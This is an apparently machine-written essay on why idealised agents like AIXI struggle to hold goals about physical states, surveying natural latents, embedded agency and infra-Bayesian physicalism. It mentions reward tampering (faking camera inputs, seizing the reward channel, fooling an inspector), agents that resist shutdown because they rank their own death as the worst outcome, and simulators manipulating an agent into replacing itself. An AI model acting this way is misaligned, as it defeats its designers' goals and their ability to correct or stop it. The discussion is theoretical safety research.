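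The two models disagree about those effects. If an agent starts at the left end and moves right three times, the old model predicts that it will see the right end, while the new one predicts that it will see neither end. The agreement condition fails for such observations, which are the ones that would make an agent change its model. Wentworth and Lorell allow the models to disagree about other observables, so the theorem can still apply to the parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly. The error bound above relaxes mediation and redundancy, but it still assumes that the models agree exactly about *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>.

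The theorem gives no guarantee in the case of the two sealed drawers. The agent's percepts never vary, so they carry no information about where the diamond is, and a new model could explain them perfectly without a variable for the diamond's location. This matches the limit from symmetry.

Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that a suitable function exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latent variables, over which parts of the world.

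### From one variable to many

A goal like making diamonds involves more than one variable. Condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, deals with models that have many latent variables, each contributing to some of the observations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates it with 36 points on a plane, which fall into four clusters that form two groups. A good model has one variable for the centre of each cluster and another for the centre of each group, while a poor one mixes all the information together. The theory scores a model by comparing how much information is attached to each set of observations with the minimum needed to describe that set.

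If two models both have perfect scores, their concepts match, meaning that each model's version of a concept is a function of the other's. A concept here is a latent variable together with all the variables above it in the hierarchy. The post shows that the agreement result for natural latents is the special case with a single shared variable. A perfect score is demanding, though, because each latent variable must be recoverable from any single observation to which it contributes. With imperfect scores, information can leak into neighbouring concepts, and the guarantees weaken.

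Human values may be much harder to fit into these theories than clusters or gases. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for reusing the same few examples, such as gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes a standard list of test cases, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, and aims to construct the latent variables for each more rigorously. In the comments, one reader doubts that even "chair" would pass, because stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another asks whether laying an ambush in war is dishonest. A third calls it an edge case at most, because calling something dishonest implies that it is bad, and an ambush sometimes isn't.

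Diamond is probably one of the easier concepts to translate. Whether a stone is diamond can be identified from almost any chip of it, so a model that explains why the chips are alike should contain that information. The theorem still requires both models to describe the chips. If the observables were photographs instead, the variable with a guaranteed counterpart would be the appearance of diamond, which cubic zirconia shares.

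## Placing the agent inside the world it models

Mennen's agent cannot affect its own calculations, AIXI-atomic runs on an impenetrable machine, and Wentworth's ideal reasoner also has a Cartesian boundary between itself and the world. Some researchers suspect that this boundary is the original mistake. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, argues in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, that an agent which knows the world only as a source of percepts can value only what it observes. She contrasts this with people, who care that someone is suffering even if they never see it.

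If an agent's hypotheses described a whole world that included the agent, its goal might refer to other things in that world. But removing the boundary between agent and environment doesn't by itself change the goal, and most proposals for removing it don't change the goal either.

### Predicting a world from inside it

Soares pictures the boundary between an agent and its environment as a wall with two slits, one for incoming percepts and one for outgoing actions. A real agent has no such wall. It is made of the same atoms or fields as everything else, and its calculations are physical processes in the same universe. MIRI's researchers use the term "naturalized induction" for the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner and physically carries out its calculations.

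Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem by being larger than the world. It runs every program, including the one that computes the world. A computer inside the world can't do that, and limiting the programs doesn't help. A predictor that considers only programs of up to *l* bits that run for up to *t* steps per cycle has to run all of them, so it needs more than *t* steps per cycle itself. Any world that contains the predictor also needs more than *t* steps, so none of the programs it considers can be such a world, and the predictor, as Soares puts it, "would assign zero probability to its own existence".

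For example, if there are a thousand programs and *t* is a million, the predictor needs up to a billion steps per cycle, while the most computationally demanding world it can consider takes a million. Raising *t* to a billion raises the predictor's maximum to a trillion.

AIXItl has this defect, and AIXI has a similar one. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any of the environments it considers, so none of its hypotheses can contain a working AIXI.

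Such an agent can still predict its camera images well, using a program that models the room without the agent's processor. But none of its hypotheses include that processor as an object that can break. The robot at the edge of the cliff in *The Problem with AIXI* is in this position.

Nobody has stated naturalized induction as precisely as Solomonoff stated his own problem. The hypotheses should be worlds that contain the agent, but Soares points out that no one has defined what it means for a Turing machine to contain an algorithm. It is also unclear how to score such an agent. The agent might deserve credit for building a better sensor or for making its surroundings easier to predict, but neither possibility arises in Solomonoff's problem.

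### The Heating Up game

Soares uses a small game to show what the boundary leaves out. A box holds ten prizes, and its designers intend each agent to take only one. The agent can instead take all ten if it cracks the box by reversing a hash, a scrambling function that is easy to apply but takes an enormous amount of computation to undo. The box also contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat.

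| What the agent does | Does it overheat? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one prize without much calculation | No | 1 |
| Works on the hash, gives up and takes one prize | Yes | 0 |
| Reverses the hash on a very efficient processor and takes all ten | No | 10 |
| Reverses the hash on an ordinary processor and takes all ten | Yes | 0 |

Each of the two actions can bring either of two rewards, depending on how the agent chose it. An environment in AIXI's sense cannot represent how much the agent calculated. Soares concludes that no combination of agent and environment in Legg and Hutter's measure can represent this game.

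A designer could measure how hot one computer gets and write the results into the environment. But that environment would describe the game only for that computer, so it couldn't be used to compare agents. AIXI would also still choose only between actions, and couldn't choose to compute less, because its equation fixes the calculation.

Defining the game properly requires locating the agent in the world and specifying what it could have done. A deterministic agent in a deterministic world does only one thing, so asking about its alternatives means asking what would happen if a program gave an output it doesn't give. Soares writes that this kind of reasoning is not yet well understood.

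An agent that mastered the game would have a reason to keep its processor cool, but its goal would still be to maximise its reward. Soares therefore treats the choice of goal as a separate problem. He argues that even with a clean boundary between agent and environment, an agent rewarded for smiling faces on video would very likely hold a photograph of smiling faces in front of its camera.

### What bridge rules cost

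AIXI-atomic's programmers supplied the rule that connects its model to its percepts, but AIXI has to learn its own bridge rule. The laws of physics describe quantum fields, but not what a particular pixel of a particular camera will show. If one of AIXI's programs simulates physics, it must also contain instructions for finding and reading the agent's camera in the simulated world, and for converting the agent's actions into motor movements.

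Kosoy and Appel think in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) that the bridge rule probably takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics. The universal prior is supposed to reflect the simplicity of the world, but even the true hypothesis isn't simple if it has to include a long bridge rule.

By Solomonoff's theorem, the extra bits add only a limited amount to a predictor's error, but Kosoy and Appel argue that they can hinder practical learners far more. For instance, an agent that gets no reward until it guesses a binary password of *n* digits needs time that grows like 2<sup>n</sup>, so a 20-digit password can take about a million attempts.

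Bridge rules also lead to strange beliefs. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, and every pixel turns black for the first time. The agent might consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. This condition is very short when written in terms of percepts. If the exception adds only 10 bits, the hypothesis has about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, and no past percept contradicts it. Writing the exception in terms of physics might take thousands of bits, because it would have to single out this camera from all the other matter in the universe.

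Kosoy's most serious worry is that the complexity of bridge rules makes "Christiano's hack" easier. She told Filan that the superintelligences simulating the agent could record the simulated percepts somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of electrons, whereas the pixels of a real camera are hard to describe. If this made the simulation hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one, the agent would give it 2<sup>100</sup> times as much weight. The simulators could then make the agent expect a disaster unless it replaced itself with a program of their choice. The agent would replace itself before it could find out that no disaster was coming.

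### An agent on the world's tape

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who devised the delusion box, proposed several ways to place an agent inside the computation of its universe, an approach they called space-time embedded intelligence. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* summarises the most extreme version, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. The machine can change or erase those bits like any others, so no boundary remains between the agent and its environment.

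The same paper says this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but expresses doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Soares objects that the model's user must first supply a probability distribution that already expresses their beliefs about the world. The model therefore does little to explain how to arrive at such beliefs, which is the problem of naturalized induction.

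This model also doesn't make it easier to state a goal about diamonds. Designers would know which bits on the tape were the agent, but would still have to find out which of the others represented diamonds, just as they must with the work tapes of AIXI's programs.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Other proposals stay closer to AIXI. In 2015, researchers at MIRI constructed reflective AIXI, an agent that can consider worlds containing agents as powerful as itself. The agent and its hypotheses can both use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer, including questions about machines that use the same oracle. With this oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so the true world can be among its hypotheses.

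*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. A computer can approximate a suitable oracle, and therefore reflective AIXI, better the longer it runs. No one has proved that AIXI can be approximated this way. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, however, and it's unclear how it would handle an agent that improves its own program. Its goal is also still defined over percepts, as AIXI's is.

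The paper's own subject is a more direct modification, called joint AIXI. AIXI predicts percepts and treats its actions as given. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's prior to the entire sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program might have produced both. Write *h* for the history before cycle *t*, and ξ<sub>U</sub> for the universal prior over such sequences. The probability of the next percept is then

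$$\xi^{U}(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}$$

A hypothesis now gains weight when it correctly predicts the agent's own actions. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. In one, pressing a button gives a reward of 1, and the agent presses it with probability 0.9. In the other, pressing the button gives no reward, and the agent presses it with probability 0.1. AIXI values pressing at 0.5, because it doesn't treat its choice as evidence about the world. Joint AIXI reasons that if it presses, it is probably in the world where it was likely to press, so it gives that world a weight of 0.9 and values pressing at 0.9. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory.

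Researchers had often assumed that this modification fails, and the paper proves one failure in a simple environment. The agent sends a 0 or a 1, and its percept is a reward equal to the number it sent. A person would soon notice that the percepts copy the actions. But the paper proves that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this, and repeatedly gives the correct percept a probability below some fixed limit that is less than 1. If the limit were 0.9, fifty such cycles would reduce the probability it had given to the whole sequence of percepts to 0.9<sup>50</sup>, about 0.5%. Over time, that probability falls to zero. AIXI itself learns the rule, because "percepts copy actions" is one of its environments and no choice of actions can count against it.

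The failure requires an adversary who chooses a sequence of actions that no computer could reproduce. The paper considers this worst case because joint AIXI's real choices are also harder to compute than its hypotheses, so little can be guaranteed about them. But joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never pick such a sequence. It is unknown whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

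If the agent rescales its probabilities to add up to one, its predictions become correct and almost certain in any deterministic environment that keeps supplying percepts, whatever the actions are. According to the paper, this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question remains open.

Joint AIXI still maximises the rewards in its percepts. Designers could replace those rewards with a utility function over histories, as in Wyeth and Hutter's utility-based AIXI. The histories would now include predictable actions, but identifying diamonds from them would be no easier.

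### Embedded agents that expect to meet their own kind

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses self-prediction as the basis for a theory of how agents learn to interact. When two agents try to predict each other, each has to predict the other's predictions about it, and so on without end. An agent that sees itself as part of the world can predict its own behaviour along with everything else. The paper therefore replaces environments with "universes", which describe the agent together with its surroundings.

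Its main technical requirement is a "grain of truth", meaning that the actual universe must be among the agent's hypotheses. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth, even if the other agents keep changing as they learn. The paper uses reflective oracles to meet this requirement while keeping every computable universe among the hypotheses.

Embedded agents behave differently from AIXI when they meet similar agents. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, defecting scores higher whatever the copy does. But an embedded agent that recognises the similarity expects the copy to choose as it does, so it compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates.

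The prior favours this reasoning because universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions. For example, two unrelated agents that each take 1,000 bits to describe take 2,000 bits together. If the second is a copy of the first, describing it might take only 10 more bits, so the universe with the copy has 2<sup>990</sup> times the weight.

However, these agents' goals are still defined over their observations. They are reinforcement learners, and the sequences they predict consist of percepts and actions. Such an agent might cooperate with its copy to get more reward, but it would not value diamonds that neither of them could detect.

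### Which programs the universe runs

Kosoy and Appel's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, changes both the agent's place in the world and what it can value. It starts from the premise that an agent inside the world can never have a complete model of it. Even a partly correct model can then be hard to learn. Kosoy gives the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits follow a rule that the agent has considered, while the odd-numbered bits follow no such rule. An ordinary Bayesian learner may fail to learn even the even-numbered bits, because its errors on the odd-numbered ones distort the weights it gives its hypotheses. Joint AIXI has a similar problem when percepts alternate with adversarial actions.

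An infra-Bayesian agent represents its beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each plan by the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan. If it knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, it values a bet that pays 1 on heads at 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 on tails at 0.3. Economists call this ignorance about probabilities Knightian uncertainty.

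In infra-Bayesian physicalism, each hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and about the outputs of programs. Different hypotheses can use different physical states, such as particles in one and quantum fields in another. The programs are the same in every hypothesis, and the agent is uncertain about their outputs because it can't run them all. The two kinds of belief are connected. For example, if the agent starts a program on a computer, it expects the screen to show the program's output.

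This connection provides a test for whether the universe runs a program. The agent imagines that the program outputs 0, then that it outputs 1, and compares how the physical world would look. Suppose it knows nothing about the output except that it affects the colour of a lamp:

| If the program outputs | Chance of a red lamp | Chance of a green lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

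The agent would have no reason to think that the universe runs the program if the two rows were identical, and could be certain that it does if they had no colour in common. Here they overlap by 0.3 for red and 0.2 for green, a total of 0.5, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform extends this test to all programs at once.

The test requires Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy explained to a commenter that if the agent used ordinary probabilities, more or less every program would count as always running under the bridge transform. The universe always "runs" 2 + 2, in a sense, because it is always consistent with the answer 4. Asking whether a program is running is meaningful only if the agent has left the program's output open.

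The agent uses the same method to find itself in a hypothesized world. It knows its own source code, a program that takes a history and returns an action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it asks whether the hypothesized world would look different if this program, after seeing a red room, raised the left hand instead of the right. If so, that world runs the program on that input, which means the agent exists there and sees a red room.

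The hypothesis therefore doesn't need a bridge rule, and cameras have no special status in it. Kosoy and Appel estimate that a hypothesis in which the towel changes the laws of physics would need about as many extra bits as the agent's source code contains. The agent can also take its own existence as evidence, so it gives more weight to a theory like evolution, which explains why the agent exists.

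### A goal about computations

Kosoy and Appel can't define the agent's goal over physical states, because each hypothesis has its own set of them. They consider translating each hypothesis's physics into a fixed ontology chosen by the designers for the goal, but this translation would be another bridge rule and would bring back the same strange beliefs. For instance, a hypothesis that already defined paperclips would need few extra bits to include a physical constant that doubles when all paperclips are red.

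"Infra-Bayesian Physicalism" defines the agent's goal over which programs the universe runs and what those programs output. The list of programs stays the same when the agent adopts a new physics, so the goal doesn't have to be redefined. Kosoy told a commenter that the theory solves ontology identification by asserting that programs and their outputs are the correct ontology.

To build a diamond maximiser, designers would choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond, such as classical physics, and write a program that simulates that physics. The agent's goal would be for the universe to run this simulation through histories that contain a lot of diamond. AIXI-atomic had to explain its percepts in terms of classical atoms, but this agent can use any physics for its predictions and needs the classical theory only to define its goal.

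Kosoy and Appel give a similar construction for the Game of Life, the setting of the 2012 challenge to specify an agent that makes gliders. A patch of the grid's history counts as real if it includes every earlier cell that its cells depend on, and the universe runs the rule that computes each cell from the earlier ones. The agent scores the universe by the best real patch, assuming the worst about everything outside it. If one real patch guarantees three gliders and another guarantees ten, the second determines the score. This is at least a formal answer to the challenge, and it lets the agent's hypotheses describe the world in any way.

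The test for whether a program is running also doesn't depend on how a world-model stores its data. A rule that searches a work tape for lists of atoms fails if the tape is encrypted. The bridge transform still works, because the encrypted tape would also have been different if the simulated atoms had moved differently. But each hypothesis has to specify how physical states depend on programs. The agent must learn this from its percepts, and must rely on its prior where they don't settle the question, as with program utilities.

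The designers can also choose the wrong physics. If the real world only roughly obeys classical physics, the universe may not run the classical simulation exactly, and real diamonds might then have no value to the agent, as they have none to AIXI-atomic. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the programs relevant to diamond may not be among those the universe runs. They say there is no single right definition of diamond, and they leave open what to do if the chosen physics involves chance.

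Even if everything works, a physicalist agent does not distinguish a diamond from a simulation of one. In the earlier example, a flawed program utility led the agent to fill the world with computers that simulate diamonds by mistake, but a physicalist agent that did this would be pursuing its goal correctly. A designer who wanted physical diamonds would object to this consequence. Kosoy accepts it and says that some people may find it liberating, because it no longer matters whether the world is itself a simulation.

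### Why more can never be worse

The theory's strangest requirement is the monotonicity principle, according to which the agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer programs. Suppose an agent without memory cares only about being in a red room or a green room. The principle allows the first set of utilities below but not the second:

| What the universe runs | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
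| The agent in neither room | 0 | 0 |
| The agent in the red room only | 3 | 3 |
| The agent in the green room only | 1 | −2 |
| The agent in both rooms | 3 | 1 |

The second agent would rather not exist than be in the green room. The principle rules out this preference because the bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. A more detailed physics might always reveal further programs, perhaps running below the level of quantum fields. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it would have to assume that any program it dislikes is running anyway, so it would have no reason to stop it.

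It follows that the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and that creating another, unconnected world can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself never do harm. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. In their construction for selfish agents, the best-off copy determines the score, so one copy in a pleasant room can make up for any number in unpleasant ones.

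A diamond maximiser could accept this principle, but most people can imagine a world that would be worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses. They think it most plausible that ideal physicalists must obey the principle and that humans are not ideal physicalists. The theory may also be wrong, but the most obvious technical fix would disrupt how hypotheses behave when the agent learns a more detailed physics, and they expect this to damage learning. They also suggest that people who seem to prefer death to a terrible life may really be uncertain whether death is the end, or that perhaps we should accept the principle.

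They also ask how much harm an AI would do if it adopted a person's goals in this form. They expect that in all probable scenarios the results would be close to what the person wanted. The AI would choose wrongly if it had to decide between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but by then something else would already have gone badly wrong. They caution that they may have overlooked other failures.

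In a review about a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". She had found no new problems but had made little progress on the open ones. She still considered the theory her best guess about naturalized induction.

Few others have tested that judgement. One reader interested in naturalized induction wrote that they couldn't comment because they were "very very confused" by the mathematics, and others asked for a non-mathematical introduction. Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved that their agents learn well. There is no physicalist counterpart of AIXI, because the theory evaluates an agent through its source code, and an incomputable agent has no finite source code.

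### Boundaries and goals are separate choices

The proposals differ in both respects, and all four combinations occur:

| | Goal about percepts or histories | Goal about the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent outside the world** | AIXI, utility-based AIXI | Mennen's agent, AIXI-atomic |
| **Agent wholly or partly inside the world** | Reflective AIXI, joint AIXI, the embedded universal agents | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |

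The Cartesian boundary therefore can't be what prevents AIXI from having a state goal. Mennen's agent has a state goal despite having a boundary, and joint AIXI still seeks reward even though it predicts its own actions. Reflective AIXI, joint AIXI and the embedded universal agents do not help solve the ontology problem. Space-time embedding belongs in the lower row, but it doesn't help designers identify diamonds on the tape.

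Infra-Bayesian physicalism gives an agent a goal about the state of the world, defined by the computations the universe runs. In the sealed vault, a physicalist agent would have a reason to press the button or leave it alone, provided the universe runs the right simulation wherever there are diamonds. But two worlds made of different stuff are equally good under this goal if they run the same programs with the same outputs. Designers who care about the stuff itself would still need a translation from physics to diamonds, and Kosoy and Appel rejected such a translation as another bridge rule.

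Without the boundary, an agent could model its own hardware and so, unlike Mennen's agent, foresee damage to its stored utility function and guard against it. But if its goal were defined over its percepts, it could use the same model to find the part of its hardware where the reward arrives.

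## What the failure shows about idealised agent models

AIXI is idealised in at least four ways. It has unlimited computing power, it receives its reward as part of its input, its hypotheses can take any form, and a Cartesian boundary separates it from the world. Any of these might explain why it can't have a goal about diamonds. For each one, researchers have described agents that lack it, so we can check each explanation separately.

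### Which idealisation is to blame

| Idealisation dropped | Resulting agent | Does the problem remain? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power | AIXItl | Yes | It still follows the policy with the highest estimated reward, and having fewer programs to consider makes none of them easier to read. |
| The reward channel | Utility-based AIXI, Mennen's agent | Yes | A history utility can't separate worlds that give the same percepts, and a program utility has to find diamonds on a work tape in an unknown format. |
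| Hypotheses of any form | AIXI restricted to atomic universes | Yes | Designers could find the diamonds in every hypothesis, but the agent would still rank futures by reward. |
| The Cartesian boundary | Joint AIXI, reflective AIXI | Yes | The agent can predict its own actions or model agents like itself, but it still maximises reward. |

The failure doesn't come from any single idealisation, and dropping two at once works better than dropping one. AIXI-atomic drops the reward and the free choice of hypotheses. It would have the right goal in a world of classical atoms, but not in ours. Infra-Bayesian physicalism drops the reward and the boundary between agent and environment, but it can't distinguish a diamond from a simulation of one.

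Limits on computing power change the problem without removing it, because a machine that can't run AIXI-atomic's simulations has to change its ontology as it learns.

Limits might also make a machine's concepts easier to recognise. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes Neil Lawrence's argument that people have to form deep models of the world and a hierarchy of abstract concepts because they think much faster than they can speak. Digital systems exchange data so quickly that they may never need such concepts, or may form very different ones. The report adds that training on human data seems to give large models some grasp of human concepts, but that it is unclear whether this is enough.

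### A solution to a different problem

MIRI's researchers conclude that AIXI solves a different problem from the one real agents face. Soares distinguishes AIXI from the problem it was meant to solve, which is to find agents that score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure. He accepts that AIXI solves it, apart from a few quibbles.

One minor objection concerns a version of AIXI that always looks a fixed number of cycles ahead. Suppose that by pressing a button, the agent loses 1 point immediately, gains 10 points in the last cycle it can foresee, and loses 100 points in the cycle after that. Each press loses the agent 91 points overall, but it keeps pressing indefinitely because it expects to gain 9. A longer horizon doesn't help if the gain and the larger loss are delayed by the same number of cycles. This is a flaw in how AIXI pursues reward, and someone could repair it without changing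 what the agent pursues. The ontology problem is different, because an agent could solve Hutter's problem perfectly and still leave the sealed vault empty.

Soares writes that if real agents faced Hutter's problem, building a general intelligence would reduce to approximating AIXI. He thinks nobody has stated the real problem in a comparable way, let alone solved it. He expects any solution to be impractical and almost certainly incomputable, but he wants one anyway. Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable too, and it gave researchers the universal prior and Kolmogorov complexity. Assuming unlimited computing power also removes every obstacle that faster computers could overcome, so if nobody can describe a diamond maximiser even under that assumption, something is missing from the theory.

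Soares argues that without a theory, nobody could justify high confidence in a machine smarter than its designers. Tests alone can't provide that confidence, he argues, so designers need to know which problem they are asking the machine to solve. Practical systems may still work without a theory, as steam engines did for decades before anyone stated the laws of thermodynamics.

### A standard to modify

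Hutter and Wyeth see AIXI as a standard that researchers should modify where it falls short. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, they accept that AIXI is like a person playing a video game who affects the game only through the buttons and never suspects that the game is computing him. They object that researchers usually assume, rather than prove, that the obvious modifications fail.

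Results about joint AIXI support their complaint. Its predictions can fail in an environment that just copies its actions, as researchers might have guessed, but rescaling its probabilities fixes this. Researchers could not have learned both facts from the general observation that AIXI is not part of its environment.

Defenders of AIXI argue that the exact reason it fails in such cases should be informative, because even critics usually accept it as an excellent model of a superintelligence in a restricted setting. Researchers in computational complexity routinely turn similar obstacles into theorems. The defenders also suspect that the boundary between agent and environment needs only a small fix, since people believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from the physical world and survived. One objection is that AIXI is incomputable, so a theorem about it is not certain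 to apply to any machine until someone proves a matching theorem for the approximation that the machine runs.

The critics' case about goals only partly meets this demand for proof. They can prove that no function of the history distinguishes two worlds with the same percept probabilities. They have no such proof for the black-box argument, and it isn't obvious what one would look like. A useful theorem would have to cover the programs that AIXI weights most heavily as models of the real world, and nobody has seen those programs.

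### Goals that nobody should write by hand

A third group of researchers thinks idealised models mislead people about what to build. AIXI and its variants encourage designers to write down a rule that ranks every possible outcome. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Alex Turner called objective maximisation "an unnatural or improper frame" for giving advanced AI the properties people want. He described an agent that considers every outcome it could bring about and uses a rule it has been given to work out which is best.

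A rule used this way has to be right about outcomes its author never imagined. In the example of a flawed program utility, an error in hypotheses with a combined weight of 1% was enough to make the agent simulate diamonds. The Arbital commenter who blamed the diamond example for the confusion similarly objected that diamond tempts people to write the rule themselves.

Some critics would have the agent ask what people, as they are now, would want it to do at this moment. The agent would then care about the future only through their wishes, so designers would not have to assign a value to every possible world or specify diamonds, happiness and everything else people value. This would make the ontology problem smaller, but the agent would still have to find people in its model and recognise them after the model's physics changed.

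MIRI's researchers could accept much of this, since they used the diamond example only to test whether a theory could connect any goal to the world. The disagreement is over whether an agent that learns what people want would make that connection without such a theory.

### Best by which measure

AIXI's defenders and critics both call it optimal, but the word has a narrow meaning here. An agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure equals its expected reward under the mixture ξ. AIXI maximises this quantity by definition, so no agent can score higher. It gets the highest average reward under a particular prior, which depends on the choice of universal machine. As Genewein and colleagues point out, it doesn't get the highest reward in every environment.

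In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show how much this choice matters. They start with an ordinary mixture ξ and any policy that a computer can follow, such as always waiting. Then they construct an environment ν that produces the same percepts as ξ for as long as the agent obeys the policy. If it ever disobeys, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new prior combines the two:

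$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here ε is a small positive number. The new mixture still gives some weight to every environment in ξ, so it counts as universal. Leike and Hutter call it a dogmatic prior because it makes the agent follow an arbitrary policy to avoid hell.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.01, and the agent expects an average reward of 0.1 from waiting. The relative weight of ν is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. If the agent does anything other than wait, it expects at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so it waits. Since ν and ξ predict the same percepts while it waits, their relative weights never change, and the agent never finds out that the threat is empty. It would try something else only if the average reward it expected from waiting fell to 0.01 or less.

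The same method can make AIXI worse than random guessing at predicting bits. If the policy predicts only every third bit correctly, it earns an average reward of 1/3, which is enough to keep the agent following it. Random guessing would earn an average of 1/2.

A few extra bits are enough to do this damage. With ε at 0.01, programs for the original machine need about seven more bits on the new one. By Solomonoff's theorem, seven bits raise the limit on a predictor's total squared error over an infinite sequence by about 2.4. The change can do more harm to an agent that always waits, because it never sees what its other actions would have brought, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed.

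An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when a judge uses a different one. A policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the judge chooses a suitable machine.

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on a prior, but it also doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, not only AIXI, meets this condition. Wherever a policy and its rival first choose different actions, some computable environment rewards the policy with 1 forever and the rival with 0.

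Designers couldn't reliably exclude the dogmatic prior for a simple policy by banning machines that are hard to translate into an ordinary one, because that prior needs only short translations in both directions. Leike and Hutter point out that such a ban would also require people to agree on the ordinary machine first.

AIXI's defenders reply that the result is natural. Any choice of machine reflects some knowledge about which things are simple, and an agent that expects an experiment to be ruinous is right to avoid it. Its designers can correct its beliefs by showing it records of what other actions lead to. This is a fair defence of AIXI's behaviour, but it means that AIXI is optimal only relative to beliefs somebody chose for it.

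Agreement on a universal machine wouldn't help with diamonds, because the measure would still count only the reward in percepts.

### What the upper bound covers

*From AGI to ASI*, a report on progress from AI at the level of a typical person to artificial superintelligence, uses AIXI as the endpoint of a scale of intelligence. Its authors include Hutter, Legg, Wyeth and Orseau. The report's example of superintelligence is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. On this scale, AIXI lies above any such system, and better and better machines could approach it.

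The bound applies to learning. On average over all computable environments, no prediction method makes fewer errors than Solomonoff's, and no agent earns more reward than AIXI. Genewein and colleagues warn that a trained model has already seen a great deal of data, so it should be compared with an AIXI that has received the same data. Even then, a specialised algorithm may do better on a particular set of benchmarks, although AIXI must eventually overtake it as the benchmarks include more of the computable tasks.

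The report describes a task as a computable function that assigns a reward to each change in the environment's state and each action. The agent receives this reward as part of its percept, so its goal is still not about physical states, even if the function counts the diamonds in a vault. A vault whose contents determine the reward is no longer sealed, and the environment effectively contains an inspector who never makes a mistake. The bound therefore covers making diamonds when each diamond brings a reward, but not diamonds that never affect a percept. A reward obtained by fooling an inspector also counts as a success under the bound.

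Genewein and colleagues list several shortcomings of the theory. AIXI is incomputable, it lies outside its own class of hypotheses, and average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that should be useful in ours. Their list does not include the problem of giving AIXI a goal about physical states. They say that many consider the choice of universal Turing machine irrelevant in the limit, because one machine can simulate another with a fixed increase in program length, but that the choice may matter in practice. Leike and Hutter's result is stronger, since a fixed increase of seven bits can stop an agent from learning, however long it runs.

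The report compares AIXI's theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately explain how to build a combustion engine. Thermodynamics does limit how much work an engine can get from its fuel, whatever the work is for. Similarly, AIXI can be read as a limit on how much reward an agent can expect, whether or not the reward tracks what its designers want.

### Whether the argument carries over to trained systems

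AIXI consists of a predictor and a planner, and today's AI systems more closely resemble the predictor. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text can count as a limited approximation of universal prediction. Under AIXI's design, turning that model into a general agent would require adding explicit planning. Genewein and colleagues say the extent to which models learn to plan implicitly when developers train them further with rewards is an open question.

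The critics' argument applies most directly to agents that plan for reward, and training with rewards need not produce such agents, as Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose the reward signal alone over a pizza that brought no reward.

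His argument rests on what reward does during training. In a simple method called REINFORCE, a network with adjustable numbers θ gives each action *a* a probability π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *h*) after the history *h*. The agent acts, receives a total reward *R*, and the method changes the numbers:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

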